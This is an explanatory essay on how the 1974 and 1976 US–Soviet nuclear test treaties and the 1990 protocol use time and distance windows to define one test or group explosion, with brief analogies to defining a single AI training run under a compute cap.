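# Time and distance windows that define one nuclear test, and whether they could define one AI training run

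## The two treaties, and why a limit needs a unit

In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on two treaties that cap underground nuclear explosions at 150 kilotons. The first covers weapon tests, and the second covers explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging a canal. Both remain in force between the United States and Russia. A country can set off several devices at almost the same moment, so each treaty needs a rule for when several detonations count as one.

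If a country sets off two 100-kiloton devices together in neighbouring shafts, whether it has broken a 150-kiloton limit depends only on the definition of "one test". Each device is well under the limit if counted separately, but together they make a 200-kiloton test, a third over it. A cap on the computation that goes into an AI model raises the same difficulty.

### Yield, underground testing and salvos

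The yield of an explosion is the energy it releases, usually measured in kilotons (kt). One kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, which by convention is 4.184 trillion joules. The treaty limit of 150 kt is about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*. The two countries had earlier tested much larger bombs. Castle Bravo, the most powerful American test, reached 15,000 kt in 1954, and the Soviet Tsar Bomba reached about 50,000 kt in 1961.

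Both of those went off in the open air. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which left only underground tests. For an underground test, engineers drill a shaft or drive a tunnel, place the device deep inside, run cables back to the surface and pack the hole so that the radioactive debris stays below. The spot where the centre of the explosive sits is called the emplacement point, and it gives a treaty a definite place to measure distances from.

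A salvo is several devices that go off together or nearly so, whether or not a treaty counts them as one test. The usual reason for firing a salvo is to save money. Deep holes, crews, instruments and evacuating the area are all expensive, and devices fired together share much of that cost. A laboratory with many designs can also test them faster this way. Salvos have a separate use in excavation. One buried charge makes a round crater, so digging a channel takes a row of charges that go off together, so that their craters merge into a trench.

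The Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *PNE Treaty* lists harbours and canals as the uses for peaceful nuclear explosions. American interest in such explosions had mostly gone by the time of the second treaty. *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1976), a US government briefing paper, acknowledged that American work had found no application that was both technically feasible and economically viable, and that the United States planned no more experiments. The Soviet Union was still running its programme, so any rule about peaceful salvos would apply mainly to Soviet ones.

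### The treaties and their status in 2026

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, commonly called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT), in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It forbids any underground weapon test with a yield above 150 kt from 31 March 1976. It also requires each country to keep the number of its tests "to a minimum", but does not specify a number. Article III excludes peaceful explosions and commits the two governments to a separate agreement on them. Gerald Ford and Brezhnev signed that agreement, the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty (PNE Treaty), on 28 May 1976.

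Without the second treaty, a country could have evaded the TTBT by testing a large warhead and calling it engineering, because a device that digs a canal uses essentially the same technology as one that arms a missile. The negotiators therefore made location determine which treaty applies. Every underground nuclear explosion at a declared weapon test site counts as a weapon test, whatever the country says it is for. The declared sites were the Nevada Test Site, Novaya Zemlya in the Russian Arctic and Semipalatinsk in what is now Kazakhstan. The PNE Treaty covers explosions everywhere else, which must also serve an actual peaceful purpose.

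Both treaties cap a single explosion at 150 kt, but they treat groups of explosions differently. Setting off two 100 kt devices simultaneously in neighbouring shafts in Nevada would be an illegal test. The same pair at an engineering project elsewhere could be legal, because the PNE Treaty lets a group exceed 150 kt in total, up to 1,500 kt, if the other country can identify each explosion and measure its yield.

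Neither treaty entered into force until 11 December 1990. The two governments had pledged to respect the 150 kt limit from March 1976, but ratification stalled over verification. They ratified the treaties after trying out each other's methods of measuring yield in joint experiments and rewriting the protocols, the annexes that set out how each country may check on the other.

The TTBT of 1974 caps the yield of a "test", but neither the treaty nor its original protocol defines the word. The new protocol of 1990 also added a definition, which counts explosions within 0.1 second and a two-kilometre circle as one test. The PNE Treaty had its own definition from the start, which allows gaps of up to five seconds between explosions and links of up to 40 kilometres between their locations.

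Each treaty renews every five years unless one country gives notice at least six months before the term ends. Counting from December 1990, the current term began on 11 December 2025 and lasts until December 2030. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), dated five days into that term, lists the United States as a party to the TTBT, and there is no public sign that either country has given notice since. Neither country may terminate the PNE Treaty while the TTBT is in force.

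It is slightly odd that the TTBT has survived. New START, the last treaty that capped the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. DiNanno (2026), the American under secretary of state for arms control, announced "the end of U.S. unilateral restraint" in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, without mentioning the TTBT.

The cap has applied to few tests since it became binding. The last Soviet test was in 1990 and the last American one in 1992 (Rusten 2026, *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*), and both countries have declared moratoria. According to NTI, neither has carried out a peaceful nuclear explosion since the PNE Treaty entered into force.

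The definitions still have some relevance, though. The U.S. Department of State (2025) included a section on the TTBT in its April 2025 report on other countries' compliance. *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2025) quotes an earlier American assessment, which raised the concern that Russia may be releasing nuclear energy "from an explosive canister". Such a release would bear on Russia's duty under the TTBT to give notice of tests. The quoted phrase comes from the 1990 protocol's definition of an explosion, so the dispute over these very low-yield experiments depends partly on what the treaty counts as an explosion.

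The cap could matter again. In October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary soon ruled out explosive tests, but Rusten does not consider the matter settled. If either country resumed full-scale underground testing, the limit in force between them would be 150 kt per test.

### A cap needs a unit and a ban does not

How much a yield limit restricts testing depends on which explosions are added together. Suppose a rule groups all of a country's explosions into units and limits the total yield of each unit to *L*, say 150 kt. If every explosion is its own unit, the rule limits only the size of each explosion, and the country may fire as many 150 kt devices as it likes. If all the explosions at one test site in one year form a unit, their combined yield may not exceed 150 kt.

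If *L* is zero, it doesn't matter how anyone groups the explosions. Yields are never negative, so a single forbidden explosion puts the total of any group that includes it above zero. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 needs no time or distance window because it sets the limit at zero. Its first article, which the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) reproduces, forbids the parties to set off any nuclear explosion, whether as a weapon test or for another purpose.

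What a ban does need is a floor, meaning a definition of what counts as a nuclear explosion in the first place. The CTBT's negotiators settled on any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, according to Rusten. (Supercritical means that each round of splitting atoms sets off a larger one.)

A current dispute shows how the time between two explosions can matter under a cap but not under a ban. The United States alleges that China carried out a secret test at its old test site near Lop Nur on 22 June 2020, and China denies it. *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) reports that the organisation that runs the CTBT's monitoring network found "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" on that day. Both were far below 500 tons of TNT, the size at which the network can confidently judge an event's cause. Under a ban, nobody needs to decide whether the two events count as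 one test or two, because China broke the rule if either was nuclear. Under a cap, if the two explosions were much larger, the length of the gap could determine whether anyone had broken the rule.

The older caps still matter because the CTBT is not in force. The treaty has 188 signatures, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). It cannot take effect until 44 specific states have ratified it, and nine of them have not. The United States and China have signed without ratifying. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

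The weapon-test treaty adds yields together because a limit on each device would be hard to verify. Such a limit would otherwise serve the treaty's purpose of holding back the development of larger warheads, since a designer learns little about a 200 kt device from firing two 100 kt devices side by side. But seismic instruments far from a group of explosions register only the group's total yield, as the briefing paper *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* explained in 1976. If a country were allowed to fire two 100 kt devices at once, it could produce a signal that looks from abroad like one illegal device, and it could also pass off one illegal device as two legal ones.

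The choice of unit also matters well below the cap. Under the 1990 protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, the other country may inspect the site of a test with a planned yield above 35 kt and may measure the yield of one above 50 kt. If two 30 kt devices count as one test, their combined yield is 60 kt and the other country may do both. If they count as two tests, each falls below both thresholds, and the other country ordinarily has no right to do either.

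### The same question for AI training

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists largely of a long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights repeatedly until the model does its task better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or one multiplication. For language models, a common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. By this rule, a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

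A training run is a stretch of computation that adjusts a model's weights. Some laws already impose duties when training compute exceeds a set amount. Suppose a law also capped a single run at 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, saves the weights, waits a month, then loads them and trains with another 6 × 10²⁴. This could count as two runs, each well under the cap, or as one run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth over it. The pair of 100 kt devices raises the same question, but the second device gains nothing from the energy of the first, whereas the second stretch of training starts from the weights that the first produced.

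### Total windows and chain windows

For explosions, the treaties use windows, which are fixed limits of time or distance within which separate events count as one. A window can work in two ways, as in the example of a bus fare. Suppose a city lets passengers make several rides on one fare, and a passenger boards a bus at 9:00, 9:25, 9:50, 10:15 and 10:40.

Suppose a passenger boards buses at 9:00, 9:25, 9:50, 10:15 and 10:40. If a fare covers every boarding within an hour of the first, it covers the first three rides, and the passenger pays again at 10:15. This is a total window, because everything in the unit has to fit inside it. If a fare instead covers any boarding within half an hour of the previous one, it covers all five rides, and would also cover a sixth at 11:05. This is a chain window. It limits only the gap between neighbouring events, so the unit can keep growing as long as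 each boarding is within half an hour of the last.

The half-hour rule groups more rides into one unit than the one-hour rule does, even though its window is shorter. The size of a window is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its type. The TTBT uses total windows for both time and distance, and the PNE Treaty uses chain windows for both.

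## One weapon test: explosions within 0.1 second and two kilometres

The 1990 protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (TTBT) defines a test as either one underground nuclear explosion at a test site or several that take place "within an area delineated by a circle having a diameter of two kilometers" and within "a total period of time of 0.1 second". The protocol counts the yield of a test as the sum of the yields of its explosions.

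### Devices, canisters and explosions

The protocol defines most of the words in that sentence separately, and its definition of "explosion" is the least obvious. An explosion is the release of nuclear energy from an explosive canister, and a canister is the container or covering for "one or more nuclear explosives". Two devices fired in the same canister therefore count as one explosion.

In the standard arrangement for a vertical shaft, a canister may be up to 12 metres long and three metres across. The protocol gives no reason for counting canisters, but secrecy is a likely one. A country that intends to measure the other country's test receives drawings with each canister's external dimensions. It can use the drawings to count the explosions without learning how many devices are inside or how they work.

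A test site's boundary determines which treaty applies, so each country must give the other a map of every site, with the boundary's coordinates to the nearest second of latitude and longitude. A country that opens a new site or moves a boundary must send the new map at least 12 months before the first test there.

A close pair of explosions has to count as one test for the definition to make sense. A country might argue that the pair is two tests, because each explosion is also "a single underground nuclear explosion conducted at a test site", but then the second half of the definition and the rule about adding yields would have no effect.

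### Both conditions must hold

Suppose a country places devices of 40, 50 and 70 kt in three separate shafts, each device in its own canister. All three shafts lie inside a circle 1.5 km across. The country fires the second device 0.04 second after the first, and the third 0.09 second after the first. The explosions meet both conditions, so they count as one test of 160 kt. This is 10 kt over the 150 kt limit, although each device alone yields less than half the limit.

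The two governments expected some small overshoots, since designers cannot predict a yield exactly. The State Department's Office of the Historian has published instructions to Walter Stoessel, who led the American delegation in the PNE talks. The instructions record an understanding that one or two "slight unintended breaches" of the limit per year would not count as a violation. A test planned at 145 kt that yielded 155 kt might qualify as such a breach. The three devices above would not, because their planned yields add up to 160 kt.

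If the 70 kt device were in a shaft three kilometres from the other two and the firing times stayed the same, the explosions would still meet the time condition, but no circle two kilometres across could cover all three shafts. The 40 and 50 kt devices would make one test of 90 kt and the 70 kt device would be a separate test, so neither test would exceed the limit. The result would be the same if the country kept all three shafts close together and fired the 70 kt device half a second after the others.

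Both limits apply to the whole group of explosions. The 0.1 second runs from the first explosion to the last, however many there are in between. All the explosions must fit inside a circle of the specified size, which need not be centred on any of them. The circle marks out an area on a map, so depth makes no difference, and two canisters in the same vertical shaft count as being in the same place.

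For two explosions, the distance condition requires them to be no more than two kilometres apart. For three or more it is stricter, because they must all fit within a circle two kilometres in diameter. If three shafts form a triangle with equal sides of length *s*, the smallest circle that covers them has a diameter of 2*s*/√3, or about 1.15*s*. With sides of 1.9 km, that circle is about 2.2 km across, so any two of the shafts are close enough to make one test, but all three together are not.

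Total windows can overlap, a problem that chain windows do not have. Suppose a country fires devices of 80, 80 and 60 kt in neighbouring shafts at intervals of 0.08 second. The first two fit inside 0.1 second, and so do the last two, but all three span 0.16 second. If the first two are the test, its yield is 160 kt and the country has broken the limit. If the last two are the test, its yield is 140 kt, the first device is a separate test, and both tests are legal. A chain window of 0.1 second would join all three devices into one test of 220 kt.

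The definition does not settle which grouping is right. Treating any set of explosions that fits both windows as a test best protects the limit. On that reading, the first two explosions break the limit whatever happens afterwards. The question is unlikely to come up in practice, because the protocol has a separate rule about large tests less than two seconds apart.

### Verification rights above 35 and 50 kilotons

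The definition also determines when the other country may send people and instruments, because its rights depend on the planned yield of the whole test. Its right to inspect the rock and the conditions of the test begins at 35 kt. Above 50 kt, it may measure the yield on site from the shock wave, and it may also record the test at designated seismic stations inside the testing country. It may not combine the shock-wave measurement with an inspection in such a test.

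At least 200 days before the test, the testing country tells the other side whether the planned yield exceeds 35 kt and whether it exceeds 50 kt, but it does not have to announce the yield itself. The other side then has 20 days to say which of its rights it will use.

The right to measure shock waves covers "each explosion in the test". In a 60 kt test made up of three 20 kt devices, the other side may therefore measure all three explosions.

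Even if a country kept all its tests at 50 kt or below, the other side could still measure some of them with shock-wave instruments. In each of the first five calendar years after the treaty entered into force, if a country held fewer than two tests above 50 kt, the other side could still measure two of its largest tests that year. After that, the minimum fell to one a year.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) explains that the thresholds were set so far below the limit mainly to make a large violation harder to hide. A country can weaken the seismic signal of an explosion by firing it in a big cavity or in porous rock. If inspections began only at 150 kt, a country would need to make an illegal test look like one just under 150 kt. With inspections from 35 kt, it has to make the test look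 like one of about 35 kt, which is far more difficult. The committee conceded that the thresholds would be harder to monitor than the 150 kt limit.

The rights applied only to tests at least 200 days after entry into force, that is, from 29 June 1991. The Soviet Union had already carried out its last test by then. These rules have therefore opened only American tests to the other side, all from about the last 15 months of American testing.

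### Measuring a yield from the shock wave

The protocol's name for the on-site method is hydrodynamic yield measurement. Close to a nuclear explosion, the pressure is so high that rock behaves much like a fluid, and a shock wave spreads outward through it. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, explains that a larger yield makes this wave travel faster at first. Observers can work out the yield by tracking the wave during its first few milliseconds.

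To do this, the testing country drills a second hole, called a satellite hole, beside the one that holds the canister. In the standard arrangement, the two holes are about 11 metres apart. The visiting team lowers a cable into the satellite hole until it reaches at least 30 metres below the bottom of the canister's hole. The testing country's staff then fill the satellite hole around the cable.

The shock front crushes the cable and short-circuits it, first at the point nearest the explosion and then progressively further up. The American instrument for following the front is CORRTEX, which McKown, Eilers and Williams describe as a portable system developed at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. It sends electrical pulses down the cable and times their return from the crushed end. As the front climbs, the intact cable gets shorter and the pulses come back sooner. In a typical cable, each metre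 lost shortens the round trip by about ten billionths of a second. The blast destroys the cable but not the electronics.

The length of intact cable shows how high the front has climbed. If the cable is a horizontal distance *d* from the centre of the explosion, and the front has crushed it up to a height *h* above that centre, the radius of the shock wave is

*r* = √(*d*² + *h*²).

With *d* = 11 metres and *h* = 20 metres, the radius is about 23 metres. Analysts repeat the calculation for each pulse to plot radius against time, then compare the curve with those they expect for different yields in that type of rock.

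Distances and times both grow approximately with the cube root of the yield. If the yield is eight times larger, the shock wave reaches twice the radius in twice the time, and its front moves faster at any given radius. The type of rock also affects the speed, so the protocol lets the visitors collect rock samples from up to ten depths around each explosion.

The 1976 briefing paper *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* describes SLIFER, an earlier instrument of the same kind as CORRTEX. SLIFER tracked the crushing of a cable through changes in its electrical resonance. The Senate committee expected on-site measurement to be generally more accurate than estimates from seismic signals. Lamb points out, however, that it is more intrusive, because foreign technicians have to work within metres of a nuclear device for weeks.

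When a test has several explosions, this method also measures the yield of each one separately, using a cable beside each canister, whereas distant seismometers register roughly the total. The sum of the separate yields is the yield of the test as the protocol defines it.

### Rules for explosions and tests close together

The method fails if the shock wave from one explosion reaches another explosion's cable too early. The protocol therefore adds two rules for a test with several explosions if the other country has given notice that it will measure the shock waves. Neighbouring canisters must be at least 50 metres apart, and the firing times must let that country follow each shock front for at least 30 metres along the nearest satellite hole. The two countries can agree on different arrangements.

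For canisters near each other, these rules allow much less than 0.1 second between explosions. Suppose two canisters are 50 metres apart and the shock front averages roughly 4 km per second through rock, so that it crosses the gap in about 12 milliseconds. If the second device were due to fire 50 milliseconds after the first, the shock wave would wreck its cable, and probably the device too, long before it fired. The pair would easily meet the definition of one test, but nobody could measure it.

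A different rule covers separate tests. A country may carry out two tests above 35 kt less than two seconds apart only if both countries agree on how to verify them, which in effect gives the other country a veto. The rule does not add the yields together, and it applies however far apart the tests are. The table shows how it combines with the definition when a country fires two 100 kt devices.

| Gap between the explosions | Shafts 1 km apart | Shafts 5 km apart |
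|---|---|---|
| 0.1 second or less | One 200 kt test, forbidden | Two 100 kt tests, allowed only with agreed verification measures |
| More than 0.1 second but less than 2 seconds | Two 100 kt tests, allowed only with agreed verification measures | Two 100 kt tests, allowed only with agreed verification measures |
| 2 seconds or more | Two 100 kt tests, allowed under the ordinary rules | Two 100 kt tests, allowed under the ordinary rules |

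In the earlier example with the 70 kt device three kilometres away, the salvo counted as two tests, of 90 and 70 kt. Both are above 35 kt and they are almost simultaneous, so the country would still need the other side's agreement. If either test were 35 kt or smaller, the two-second rule would not apply.

The two-second rule matters partly because reported times are too coarse to check the 0.1-second window. After a test that is open to verification, the testing country reports the test's time to the nearest 0.1 second. Two explosions reported 0.1 second apart might have been almost simultaneous or nearly 0.2 second apart.

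The longest interval in the protocol is 15 minutes, and it protects what the protocol calls a reference test. An unusual layout, such as a shaft wider than four metres or a canister longer than 12 metres, can make a shock-wave measurement hard to interpret. If a test with such a layout has a planned yield above 50 kt, the other country may require a reference test with a standard layout. That country measures the yield of the reference test on site and records the seismic signals of both tests with its own instruments. Comparing the signals gives a better estimate of the unusual test's yield.

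Unless the two countries agree otherwise, neither may carry out any other test within 15 minutes before or after a reference test. This applies even to tests too small for the two-second rule, probably because waves from another explosion could spoil the seismic record needed for the comparison.

### The definition dates from 1990

Official American glossaries attribute the definition of a test to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, but the definition does not date from the treaty's signing in 1974. The treaty's five articles and the original *Protocol to the Treaty* (1974) use the word "test" without defining it. The protocol commits the two countries to exchange data on the boundaries and geology of their test sites, the coordinates of their tests, and the yields of a few tests for calibrating seismic estimates, but it sets no time or distance window.

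The protocol comes closest to defining a weapon test where it classifies all underground nuclear explosions at the declared sites as weapon tests. This separates weapon tests from peaceful explosions but leaves open whether a salvo is one test or several. The drafters may not have been thinking about salvos, since the protocol requires the yield, date, time, depth and coordinates of each calibration test, as if a test were always one explosion in one place.

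According to a Russian account, *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), negotiators wrote the 1974 treaty in about three weeks and printed it with a blank space for the yield limit, which Nixon and Brezhnev filled in at the Moscow summit. The talks on peaceful nuclear explosions (PNE) took 18 months, and the resulting treaty did define a group of explosions.

George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the new TTBT protocol, which replaced the original, in Washington on 1 June 1990 after two and a half years of negotiation. The text does not explain the choice of 0.1 second or two kilometres, though both probably reflect what distant seismometers can tell apart. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence described the protocol's limits on closely spaced tests as "specifically designed to thwart evasion", but did not discuss either number.

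The confusion about the date probably arises because publishers often reprint the 1990 protocol straight after the 1974 articles, under the 1974 signing date, and because the two protocols have nearly identical titles. The glossaries are right only about the treaty as it has stood since December 1990.

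## One group explosion: gaps of up to five seconds and 40 kilometres

Outside the declared test sites, the PNE Treaty treats several explosions as one unit if they form a "group explosion". Under Article II, successive explosions in a group must be no more than five seconds apart. It must also be possible to link all the emplacement points with straight lines between pairs of points, each no more than 40 km long. This definition has not changed since 1976.

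### How far a group can extend

Both conditions limit the gaps between explosions, not the total duration or extent of the group. Suppose a country buries five devices in a straight row, 40 km apart, and fires them from one end to the other at five-second intervals. The last explosion happens 20 seconds after the first and 160 km away, but both belong to the same group because the three explosions in between link them.

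Successive explosions in a group are at most five seconds apart, so a group of *n* explosions can last up to 5(*n* − 1) seconds.

Distance works in a similar way. A route between any two emplacement points needs at most *n* − 1 links, because it never has to pass through the same point twice. Each link is at most 40 km long, so the two points are at most 40(*n* − 1) km apart. A group reaches that length if its points lie in a straight line, each 40 km from the next. Ten explosions could therefore last 45 seconds and stretch 360 km. The treaty sets no maximum for *n*.

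Each link has to run between two emplacement points, so two 30 km lines that meet in an empty field cannot link shafts 60 km apart. But if the country puts a third device in that field and fires all three together, they form a group. With yields of 100, 1 and 100 kt, the 1 kt device in the middle makes two otherwise separate explosions part of a 201 kt group. Similarly, two explosions eight seconds apart cannot form a group by themselves, but they can if a third occurs halfway between them.

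The firing order doesn't have to follow the order on the map. Suppose shafts A, B and C lie in a row, 40 km apart, and a country fires A, then C, then B. A and C go off one after the other and are 80 km apart, but the three explosions are still a group because the distance condition requires only that links of up to 40 km join all the points.

Two groups cannot overlap, unlike two possible weapon tests. Any explosion they shared would link them in both time and space, making them a single group.

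### The same five shafts under both rules

Suppose a country digs five shafts in a straight row, 0.8 km apart, and puts a 40 kt device in each. The row is 3.2 km long.

At a test site, a circle two kilometres across can cover three neighbouring shafts, which span 1.6 km, but not four, which span 2.4 km. So even if all five devices go off at once, they count as at least two tests, such as one of 120 kt and one of 80 kt. Outside a test site, they count as one group of 200 kt. The table shows what happens if the country instead fires the devices one by one along the row.

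| Interval between one explosion and the next | Inside a declared test site | Anywhere else |
|---|---|---|
| None | At least two tests, none above 120 kt | One group of 200 kt |
| 1 second | Five tests of 40 kt | One group of 200 kt, lasting 4 seconds |
| 5 seconds | Five tests of 40 kt | One group of 200 kt, lasting 20 seconds |

If the shafts were 40 km apart, the group would remain a group, but even a simultaneous salvo would count as five weapon tests.

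The chain joins many more explosions than the circle does, but with milder consequences. Suppose the five devices in the original row yielded 60 kt each and went off at once. At a test site, any three neighbours would count as a single 180 kt test, which is illegal. Elsewhere, all five would count as a 300 kt group explosion, which the PNE Treaty permits on certain conditions.

### A larger total, with conditions

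Each explosion in a group is still limited to 150 kt, and the group's total yield is limited to 1,500 kt. If the total exceeds 150 kt, the country must carry out the group in a way that lets the other side identify each explosion and determine its yield.

This rule is less strict than the one for weapon tests, where the total may not exceed 150 kt, but stricter than the rules for firing the same devices separately. If two peaceful explosions of 100 kt are too far apart in time or distance to form a group, they have no joint limit, and the group requirement to tell them apart doesn't apply.

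The extra conditions exist because distant seismometers cannot reliably separate the explosions in a group, as the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* explained in 1976. Without measurements on site, a country could hide a device of more than 150 kt among smaller ones. According to the telegram, the negotiators had also looked hard for a way to permit single peaceful explosions above 150 kt, but found none that would keep a country from gaining the military benefits that the weapon-test treaty denied it. Article III of the PNE Treaty defers that question to an unspecified later date.

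A country is also not allowed to use the larger total to test a batch of new warheads, because a statement that the two governments agreed alongside the treaty excludes the development testing of nuclear explosives from "peaceful application".

The Soviet Union wanted the larger total mainly for digging canals. *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 1998) describes a plan to divert water from the north-flowing Pechora River into the Kama and on to the shrinking Caspian Sea. Engineers proposed to blast the central 65 km of the canal with several hundred devices, firing up to twenty at once with a total yield of up to 3,000 kt. With a total of 150 kt, twenty devices could have averaged only 7.5 kt each. In 1971 the Soviet Union tested the method with three 15 kt devices about 165 metres apart. They produced a trench 700 metres long but only 10 to 15 metres deep,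 because its waterlogged sides slumped. The canal was the standard justification for the larger total during the negotiations, although 1,500 kt was only half the largest planned salvo and far below the 7,500 to 13,000 kt that American planners had considered for single salvos on a new Panama canal. The Soviet government had largely abandoned the project by the mid-1980s.

Canal digging faced another legal obstacle. The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country conducting them, and the PNE Treaty leaves that rule in place. The United States and Sweden detected debris from the 1971 trench experiment and protested. When senators raised the problem in 1977, officials replied that group explosions could also release natural gas or break up deep ore, and that these explosions would be buried deep enough to contain the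 debris. The exchange appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties* (1977).

### The original tiers of inspection

The original 1976 protocol made inspection stricter as a group's planned aggregate yield rose. Up to 100 kt, the other country received information but could not send observers. Between 100 and 150 kt, it could send them only if both countries agreed they were needed. Above 150 kt, it had a right to send observers and measure the yield of each explosion. Above 500 kt, it could also set up a local network of seismometers. According to the U.S. Department of State, the Soviet Union had not accepted on-site observation on its territory before this protocol.

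The observers could check the rock, confirm that the site fitted the stated purpose, and watch the host country's staff lower each device and fill the hole. They measured the yields by the same basic method as for weapon tests, timing the shock wave as it crushed a cable. But for a peaceful explosion, the cable ran up the hole that held the device, so nobody had to drill a satellite hole beside it.

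Alfred Starbird, an official of the American agency that ran the nuclear weapons programme, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that discussions with the Soviet Union had assumed the method could be off by roughly 30% either way. A device that yielded exactly 150 kt might therefore give a reading anywhere from 105 to 195 kt, so the method could reveal a large violation but not a slight one.

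Cables also cannot detect an undeclared device, because observers can install them only beside devices they know about. The local seismic network was meant to detect any undeclared device hidden among the declared explosions. This risk was greater in a large group, because a hidden 100 kt device would add 50% to the yield of a 200 kt group but less than 7% to that of a 1,500 kt group.

The network could have up to five more stations than the group had devices, so a group of ten devices could have up to 15 stations. Each station had to be within 15 km of the point directly above one of the devices. Seismometers at that range are much more likely to distinguish separate explosions than those thousands of kilometres away.

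Under the original protocol, a group with a planned total yield above 500 kt also could not include "more than five individual explosions" with planned yields of 50 kt or less each. The rule makes sense only if it limits the number of small explosions and allows larger ones as well, because five explosions of 50 kt total only 250 kt.

The rule therefore indirectly limited the length of the chain. A group above 500 kt needed at least two explosions of more than 50 kt, because five small ones could supply only half of that total. It could have no more than 29 of the larger explosions, since 30 would exceed 1,500 kt, so the maximum with five small ones was 34. A group of 500 kt or less had no such limit. The protocol does not explain the rule, but it probably made an undeclared device harder to hide, since a small extra explosion would be harder to notice among dozens of other small ones.

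American officials estimated in 1977 that inspecting a group explosion of between 500 and 1,500 kt would require 23 people, 32 reels of cable and eight diesel generators, and would cost about $1.76 million. They had already spent about $7.6 million on preparations.

The two countries did not trust each other's equipment either. If the observers brought their own equipment, they had to deliver two identical sets in sealed containers. The host chose one set for them to use and could keep the other for up to 30 days, so it could check for hidden spying devices.

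### What the 1990 protocol changed

The two governments replaced the original protocol before the treaty entered into force, so the original protocol's tiers never became binding. They did not change the treaty's articles, so the definition of a group and the limits of 150 kt per explosion and 1,500 kt per group stayed the same. The 1990 replacement changed how each country could check on the other, mostly by starting inspections at much lower yields.

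| Planned aggregate yield of the group | Original protocol (1976) | Protocol in force (1990) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 35 kt | No observers | No observers |
| Above 35, up to 50 kt | No observers | Right to inspect the site |
| Above 50, up to 100 kt | No observers | Right to measure each yield or to inspect the site |
| Above 100, up to 150 kt | Observers if both countries agree | Right to measure each yield or to inspect the site |
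| Above 150, up to 500 kt | Right to send observers and measure each yield | Group allowed only with agreed procedures; right to measure each yield and use a local seismic network, or to inspect the site |
| Above 500, up to 1,500 kt | As above, plus a local seismic network; no more than five explosions of 50 kt or less | Same as for 150 to 500 kt |
| Above 1,500 kt | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The 35 and 50 kt thresholds are the same as those for weapon tests. A group of three 20 kt devices would not have brought observers under the original protocol, but the new one allows the other country to measure all three.

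The original protocol set the procedures for groups above 150 kt in advance, so a country could go ahead with one as long as it followed them. The new protocol forbids such a group unless the two countries first agree on specific procedures for identifying and measuring its explosions. Either country can therefore block the other's groups above 150 kt by withholding agreement.

The new protocol dropped the 500 kt threshold and the rule about five small explosions. It kept the local seismic network, with a lower threshold and more stations, up to eight more than the number of devices. The network's stated purpose is to identify how many explosions the group contains. It thus serves the treaty's requirement to identify each explosion, while the cables serve the requirement to determine each yield.

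A formula still sets a minimum depth, about 131 metres for a 150 kt device. In an emergency, a country may still use nuclear explosions at short notice, with a total yield of up to 100 kt, but the new protocol limits a group of emergency explosions to three unless the countries agree otherwise.

A new rule requires the country to choose the positions, firing order and intervals so that no explosion spoils the yield measurement of another. If the engineering project makes this impossible, the two countries may agree on a different method, but only for groups of 150 kt or less. A country that wants a larger group therefore has less freedom than the five-second and 40 km windows suggest, because an arrangement can fit both windows and still break this rule.

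Checking whether explosions fit the windows is fairly easy. Before a group explosion that the other country will measure or inspect, the testing country must report the planned intervals between explosions to within 0.1 second and the relative positions of the devices to within 100 metres. That precision is ample for windows of five seconds and 40 km. During a yield measurement, the observers can also receive an electrical signal at the moment of each explosion, accurate to a millionth of a second.

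Starbird acknowledged in 1977 that the Soviet Union might never trigger the inspections, because it could keep every group at or below 150 kt. Paul Warnke, who led the American arms control agency, told the same committee that he would prefer the Soviet Union to give up large groups. The 1990 protocol made inspection harder to avoid by extending it to much smaller groups.

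## Why these intervals: what distant seismometers could tell apart

The PNE Treaty's definition of a group reflects the limits of distant seismometers. The U.S. State Department's 1976 briefing paper describes a group as explosions so close in distance and time that "teleseismic means" (seismometers thousands of kilometres away) "cannot reliably distinguish and measure" their separate yields.

The same limits explain why the original protocol allowed only five small explosions in a group above 500 kt. Fred Iklé, then head of the American arms control agency, explained the reason to reporters on the morning of the signing (White House, *Press Conference of Fred Ikle*, 1976). He said the yields of small explosions would be uncertain, and a country could use that uncertainty to hide a large weapon test. If a country declared ten devices of 50 kt each but they yielded only 35 kt each, the total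 would be 150 kt short, and an undeclared 150 kt device would make up the difference.

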